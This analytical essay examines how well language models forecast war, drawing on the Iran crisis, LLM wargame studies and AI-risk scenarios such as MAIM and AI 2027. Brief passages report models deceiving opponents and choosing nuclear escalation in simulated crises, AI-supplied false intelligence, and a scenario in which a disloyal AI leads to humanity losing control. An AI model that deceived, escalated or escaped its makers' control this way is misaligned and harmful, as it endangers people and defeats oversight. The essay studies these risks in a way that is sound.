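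Li and colleagues scored each answer by how close the probability was to the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and always answering 50% scores 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic consequences (0.79), such as gas prices after Qatar stopped production. Their reasoning was that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran sank very few. The models did worse on the spread of the war to other countries and on political signals (0.67 each).

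The models' worst forecast came from a plausible argument about Iran's interests. After strikes on the nuclear site at Natanz, their average probability that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments was 82%. Gemini's reasoning was that a government facing regime change would regard the treaty as a liability. Iran had not withdrawn when the study ended. Leaving would also have had disadvantages, and states rarely leave such treaties even in wartime. A forecaster who started with that record would have needed much stronger evidence to reach 82%. On whether the United States could deploy ground troops, the models' reasoning was that air power alone could not achieve its stated aims. Their average score on that question was 0.38, worse than a coin toss.

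Flaws in the study probably make the models look better at forecasting than they are. In one answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March, and listed Iranian strikes on American bases as having already occurred. It then gave a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate. Some articles had probably been updated before Li and colleagues downloaded them. The researchers also wrote the questions knowing that war had broken out, and included no comparable crisis that ended peacefully.

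The scoring rule also rewards exaggerated confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% will score 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers may inflate the scores and advise against using the scores to rank the models. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, perhaps only because its forecasts were more cautious.

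### Systems already in use

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, has built a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The Economist asked RAND to use it on Iran in May, during a truce, for the article *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). The system, which had no access to classified intelligence, gave a 20% chance that the Iranian regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The magazine thought many experts would give a lower figure.

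A base rate helps in judging that figure. A forecaster at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, counted regime changes in countries around Iran over 25 years and started from a base rate of 2% to 4% a year. At 3% a year, the chance that the regime falls in the seven and a half months from mid-May is about 1.9%. Raising that to 20% requires evidence about 13 times as likely if the regime is going to fall as if it will survive. Iran had just lost its supreme leader in a war and had killed thousands of protesters in January, so a ratio of 13 is defensible. But the outcome will be weak evidence of who was right. The regime's survival through the year would favour a 3% forecast over a 20% one by only 1.2 to 1.

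Another AI system, Vico, gave an 89% chance on 19 February that the United States would strike Iran by 31 March. The strike came nine days later. Polymarket traders had put the same event at 60% the day before Vico's forecast, so the outcome favours Vico over the market by about 1.5 to 1. This is weak evidence, and weaker still if the forecast became known because it was right. If a system with no skill announced an 89% chance of war in ten separate crises, each with a true risk of 17%, it would have an 84% chance of at least one success to advertise. A developer can avoid this doubt by publishing every forecast before the outcome is known, including those for crises that end without war.

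AI can also corrupt the evidence used to make a forecast. In September 2026 reports emerged that false claims supplied by AI had entered American intelligence on China. An invented troop movement is harder for an analyst to discount than a forecast that looks too high, because it looks like evidence. If two later reports repeat the claim, a forecasting system may count all three as independent confirmations. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for each, one false report would raise the estimated risk of war from 5% to 59%.

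### Models that play the part of states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models make decisions for governments in invented crises, with each model running eight fictional countries at once. All five escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

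*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and teams of players simulated by language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed on many of the broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their decisions considerably.

The models in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) sounded much more like rational strategists. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. They discussed credibility, tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs. Yet at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive under a deadline.

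No government has used a nuclear weapon in any crisis since 1945, so these games would be a terrible source of probabilities. Bargaining theory offers one possible reason why the models behave differently from governments. A model playing to win a game loses nothing when simulated cities are destroyed. When neither side loses much by fighting, the bargaining range almost disappears. The model may then be reasoning correctly from payoffs that no real leader faces.

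Simulations can still help forecasters by suggesting motives or sequences of events they had not considered. But running the same game a thousand times measures how the model behaves under its instructions, and the runs are not independent observations of the government it is imitating.

### A procedure for AI forecasters

These results suggest that a language model used to forecast war should choose a reference class and state a base rate before it reads the news, because a vivid report can otherwise determine which past cases seem relevant. In a simple version of this, Metaculus instructs its own bots to give the outcome if nothing changes and to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible for most questions, but it fails when the world is changing quickly. Alexander notes that forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems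 in 2026.

Suppose the question is whether one state will invade its rival within six months, and similar build-ups have led to war in 10% of cases. The next step is to list the evidence that has appeared since the build-up began, with the date and original source of each item. Articles that repeat the same remark by one official count as one item. If the state has called up reservists, and such call-ups are three times as common in build-ups that lead to an invasion as in those that don't, the estimate rises from 10% to 25%.

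Only then should the model consider what the government wants, and it should work through several accounts of this. The probabilities here are invented.

| What drives the government | Chance that this is right | Chance of invasion if so |
|---|---|---|
| It wants concessions and is bluffing | 50% | 10% |
| It expects its position to get worse | 30% | 50% |
| It believes it would win quickly | 20% | 60% |

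Together these imply a 32% risk. This figure and the 25% rely partly on the same evidence about troops and reservists, so the forecaster should find out why they differ rather than combine them. The model may have overestimated the probability that the government fears decline, or the reference class may contain too many harmless exercises. A single account would have given a risk anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on which one the model used.

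One way to check a model for overconfidence is to ask for the probability of invasion and the probability of continued peace in separate sessions. If the answers add up to 130%, as some did for Iran, neither is reliable yet. Another is to ask for a forecast for the same country in a quiet month. If the forecast barely changes, the model is responding to the country's name. Both checks are better than asking the model whether it is sure, since general reflection hardly helped Llama.

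Combining a few good systems also helps. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the human team on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots makes the result worse, and in the summer Wilson found that all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The forecaster should then record the final probability before the outcome is known, and do the same for every crisis that meets a fixed rule, such as any build-up of more than 50,000 troops. Most of those crises will end without a war, so the records will soon show whether a system predicts war too often.

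## AI-risk scenarios that assume rational states

Some of the best-known accounts of AI risk forecast conflict between states. They describe what governments will do when a rival gets close to building a much more powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them at nearly all of it. No government has faced a rival with either, so writers mostly infer what a government will do from its interests, as many experts did with Putin in 2021.

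### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most debated forecast of this kind. It predicts that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. A rational rival would not wait, because the leading state could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

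They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals could climb a ladder of five steps:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with the training of a model
3. open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

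MAIM works as deterrence only if a rival detects the project in time, recognises what it could lead to, can disable it, and fears escalation less than waiting. The developer must also expect all this and prefer holding back to being sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the scheme needs rational actors who understand each other's position.

The developer's preference is harder to secure than it looks. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the developer, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage would leave it worse off than stopping by an amount k. If the chance of successful sabotage is s, racing is worth

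100(1 − s) − ks,

which is negative only if s is above 100/(100 + k). With k at 10, rivals would have to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter the developer. With k at 100, 50% would be enough. RAND's first response to MAIM, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that k is close to zero, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In that case only certain sabotage would deter.

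Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that MAIM can be useful even if a state races on, because the threat forces it to spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs against a determined response. The first argument is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that MAIM can slow a rival down, not that it can deter one.

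### What the critics dispute

Some objections to MAIM concern how well states can monitor each other's AI projects. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that they cannot do this well enough and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Rehman and colleagues feared that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging inspections and other forms of transparency.

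They are right that a race without MAIM would also be hard to observe. But an explicit threat of sabotage gives the developer another reason to hide its work, and AI work is easy to conceal even at a visible site. The policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). Inspectors could help, but a state would have to admit them before the crisis.

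Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, a point at which everyone knows an attack will follow. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years, and that earlier red lines are possible if states can verify them. They add that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. No rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have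 to be to trigger that response.

Under MAIM, a rival has to act before the harm, based on its estimate of what is happening inside a company's computers. The power grid is therefore a poor comparison, because everyone can see a blackout and the United States could respond after it. A company can also automate its research one task at a time, so a recursion has no clear start date. These conditions make vague red lines much more dangerous.

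Other objections concern misjudgement. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, joined Abecassis in questioning whether governments would have the foresight to consider such measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that many national security analysts already know the arguments. This shows that somebody in government would probably notice the danger, but that may not change what leaders believe. It did not in 1973 or 2023, when somebody in Israeli intelligence noticed the danger.

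Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are fragile because the projects need billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot buildings, most companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both could be right, since delaying one leading project requires far less than destroying a country's AI industry. But the attacker would only gain time, and would then face the same choice against a better protected rival.

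MAIM also treats each state as one decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds this somewhat accurate for China but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. It still considers the simplification reasonable in some cases, because the US government would probably take more control once China began to sabotage American projects. Before then, a company might cross a red line that its government had not noticed or agreed to.

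### Game models of an AI race

Game theorists model the race with fewer assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of a catastrophe.

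Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Own choice | c = 10, rival careful | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 20, rival careful | c = 20, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 34 | 60 | 24 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 56 | 40 |

With c at 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 20, a country that expects its rival to be careful should also be careful. Mutual care is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and the problem becomes one of trust. The change happens where c equals

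(0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is 16 here. This is the expected gain from accelerating, before counting the cost of the risk.

The model also implies how much trust mutual care requires. If g is the gain, c the danger, and r the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice only when r is above g/c. With g at 16 and c at 20, a government would need to be more than 80% confident that its rival will be careful. If c were 160, the threshold would fall to 10%. So even governments that agree the race is more dangerous than it is worth may race, unless the danger is many times greater than the gain or they can check on each other.

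The result depends heavily on the assumption that both governments judge the risk the same way. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, the first will accelerate regardless and the second will too once it knows this, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race. The result depends almost as much on the assumption that the full cost c arrives as soon as one country accelerates, which means the second can join in without adding to the danger. If joining in raised the risk by more than g, a government would do better to stay careful even against a rival that was racing. Abraham and colleagues list both points among the model's limitations.

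The model also has a repeated version, in which the countries choose again each round and p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in that round. If each country keeps to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual care is stable when being careful earns at least (g − c)(1 − p)/p more per round than accelerating alone. In the first example g − c is 6, so the required difference is 0.67 when p is 90% and 6 when p is 50%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Countries can also threaten to punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can detect the acceleration.

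Neither version lets a country attack the other, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds that option. The players are the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but in the basic game the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

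The equilibrium follows from the assumption that sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does. In practice it might not be, because the victim could discover the sabotage and retaliate severely enough to make it the worse choice. Several writers also think the basic payoffs are wrong. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but rejects that description of the AI race. Until somebody measures the payoffs, researchers can use these models to identify which beliefs would lead to sabotage, but not to estimate how likely it is.

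### Governments in narrative scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story in prose. China steals an advanced model from the leading American company, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Researchers then find signs that the company's newest AI is not loyal to its makers. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down, knowing that China is only months behind. In one ending the committee races on and humanity loses control, and in the other it slows down and keeps control.

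The governments in *AI 2027* are fairly good strategists. They know roughly how far ahead or behind they are, retaliate in proportion, and consider military strikes but avoid a great-power war. The disaster in the first ending comes from a wrong belief about the AI itself. The story therefore depends less on perfect rationality than MAIM does, but it still assumes that both governments understand the importance of AI early and follow the race closely.

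*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants disagreed about what AGI was and therefore about how much time they had, whereas the game models assume no such disagreements.

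### Preventive attack and leaders' beliefs

Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess the risk of war most directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They developed a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

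Bargaining theory suggests that the risk of war should depend mainly on the size of the expected shift in power relative to the losses from fighting, and on the chance that an attack would prevent the shift. A state that has AGI knows that the technology works and may have new ways to attack with few losses. A state that is behind has to act on a guess about the secret project of a rival that may soon become much stronger. This would explain why monopolies are more dangerous, and it counts against MAIM, which mainly expects attacks by the state that is behind.

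Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is than on how close leaders think it is. He also points out that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to better use, and a preventive attack would destroy what it wanted to steal.

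In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He concludes that advisers who explain the technology to policymakers may be raising the risk of conflict, but that staying silent leaves governments unprepared.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government study the feasibility of using diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. Governments study many attacks that they never carry out, so the recommendation is only weak evidence that an attack is likely. But it weakens the objection that nobody in government would think of attacking.

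### Fearon on AI and nuclear weapons

James Fearon, whose 1995 article started modern bargaining theory, thinks the people who expect AGI to upset the balance of power have forgotten how nuclear weapons changed it, as he writes in a chapter for the same volume as Mueller. Before 1945, a state's survival depended on the size of its forces compared with its enemy's. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

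AGI could undermine nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence possible, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, without having tested the plan. If the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% it is 82%, which still leaves the attacker with nearly one chance in five of losing a city or more. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

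This fits the condition for preventive war from Fearon's earlier work. A state's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, so if the two sides would lose more by fighting than everything they are fighting over is worth, no shift in power is large enough to justify an attack. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not warrant an all-out race or a pre-emptive strike. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

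Fearon's argument is stronger against the upper steps of the MAIM ladder than against the lower ones. A covert cyberattack is far less destructive than a nuclear war, so a government could find it worthwhile over a much smaller shift in power, as long as it believed the conflict would stop there. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would also accept very heavy losses. Fearon allows that fear of a first strike could make an existing crisis more dangerous, even if few leaders would plan such a strike in peacetime.

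### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state total dominance. His alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep up technologically, and protect its society and AI industry against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes a strategy for surviving the transition, whoever wins the race and however fast it goes.

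These proposals contradict MAIM on whether states should protect their data centres. Mazarr wants them dispersed, hidden and hardened so that nobody gains by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a heavily protected project would cause panic. Finished defences do make an attack less attractive, but the construction period could be the most dangerous part of the plan, because a worried rival can see that its best chance to attack will soon be gone.

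Defences may also fail to deter low-cost attacks. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets cost very little, so even a small chance of success can justify them. If an attacker values disabling a project at 100 and an attempt has a 5% chance of working, the attempt is worthwhile at any cost below 5. Mueller therefore also considers threats of punishment and positive incentives, such as sharing technology. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, which may be difficult after covert sabotage.

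### If leaders take more risks or notice less

Analysts using rational actor models failed to predict the attacks by Egypt in 1973, Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022 because they misjudged what leaders wanted, knew or were willing to risk. Similar mistakes would undermine some AI-risk scenarios more than others.

| Scenario | Needs rational states? | Needs correct beliefs? | If leaders take more risk | If leaders notice less |
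|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Yes, on both sides | Yes, about the rival's progress and its readiness to attack | Developers race despite the threat, and rivals attack sooner | The project may succeed before anyone responds |
| Abraham and colleagues' race | Yes | No, but both sides must share them | They discount the danger and accelerate | They may not race at all |
| Root's mutual sabotage | Yes | Leaders must see that sabotage pays | They worry less about retaliation | They miss the chance to sabotage |
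| *AI 2027* | Partly | No, since a false belief about the AI causes the disaster | The racing ending becomes likelier | Companies make the decisions alone |
| Fearon's nuclear stalemate | Leaders must fear retaliation | Yes, about whether a first strike could work | Crises become more dangerous | Little changes unless they overlook the enemy's surviving weapons |

Greater risk-taking makes conflict more likely in nearly every row, while inattention mostly makes it less likely, at least at first. An error in the rational model could therefore make a forecast of conflict too high or too low. MAIM is the most fragile because it needs leaders alert enough to detect a threat and cautious enough to respond in small steps. A government that noticed a threat late might skip espionage and sabotage, which take time, and go straight to open attacks.

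Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. This goes further than bargaining theory, in which rational states facing a shift in power still avoid fighting when they would lose more from war than from the shift, or when they doubt that an attack would work.

### How often states attack a rival's programme

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks and serious consideration of them were both more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly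 autocratic and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

A base rate of preventive strikes should exclude attacks made during a war already under way. Four cases since 1945 clearly qualify. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran was attacked in June 2025 and again in February 2026. That is 0.049 attacks a year over the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, or about a 5% chance of at least one somewhere in the world in any year. Adding four cases from wars and their aftermath raises the chance to about 9%. These are Iran's raid on the same Iraqi reactor in 1980, Iraq's raids on an Iranian reactor later in the Iran-Iraq War, and American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1991 and 1993.

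The rate depends as much on the period chosen as on the definition. Only one of the four strikes came before 2001, so the rate from 1946 to 2000 was about 2% a year. The three from 2001 to 2026 give a rate of 11%. The two attacks on Iran were also part of one conflict. Israel took part in all four strikes, so the figures partly reflect the policy of a single country.

A forecaster interested in one target needs a rate per target. The numbers of programmes and rivalries below are rough assumptions, used to show how the rate changes.

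| Reference class | Attacks | Years at risk | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme of a state without nuclear weapons (about 3 at a time) | 4 | 240 | 1.7% |
| Any serious technological rivalry (about 10 at a time) | 4 | 800 | 0.5% |
| Strategic programme of a nuclear-armed state | 0 | 500 | 0.2% |

The last row covers open attacks in peacetime and has no cases, so its rate is estimated with 1/(n + 2), the rule also used for repeated military build-ups. This rule errs towards overstating the chance of an attack. Nuclear-armed states have suffered such attacks during wars, as when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers in 2025.

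AI programmes do not fit neatly into these classes. Leading data centres are few, large and expensive, like nuclear plants, but they also serve millions of ordinary customers, and companies can move much of the work elsewhere. The United States and China, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so the last row is the best starting point for a strike on either country's territory. Fuhrmann and Kreps's risk factors suggest a higher risk, since the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge and China is highly autocratic.

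The location of a data centre may matter more than its owner's nationality. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon is based in the United States, which has nuclear weapons, but neither host country has them. American companies that build large AI facilities abroad may therefore be moving those facilities from the last row of the table to a more dangerous one.

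These rates exclude covert sabotage, which is much more common. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. A forecaster can expect the lower steps of the MAIM ladder and still put the chance of a bombing well below 1% a year.

### If AI has no precedent

One objection to using base rates here is that no past technology threatened to give one state permanent control over all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on the possibility that superintelligence would do so. If it would, the restraint of earlier governments is weak evidence of how states would act, because those governments never faced such a loss, and a base rate drawn from their behavior would underestimate the risk of war.

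There have been a few years in which a great power expected a large shift in the balance of power. Some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. American officials studied a strike on China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered one in 1969. Neither country attacked. The first case is the closest parallel to the danger Burdette and Demelash rate highest, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and let it end without a war.

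Three cases are too few to be reassuring, because the same 1/(n + 2) rule gives a 20% chance of an attack in the next such crisis. The forecast also depends on how likely such a crisis is. If there is a 10% chance that Washington or Beijing will become convinced within a year that its rival is about to gain lasting dominance, the risk of an attack that year is 2%, ten times the rate for nuclear-armed targets in the table. Mazarr's argument that progress will be gradual is a reason to lower the 10%, and Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation is a reason to lower the 20%. Someone who accepts MAIM's premises would raise both.
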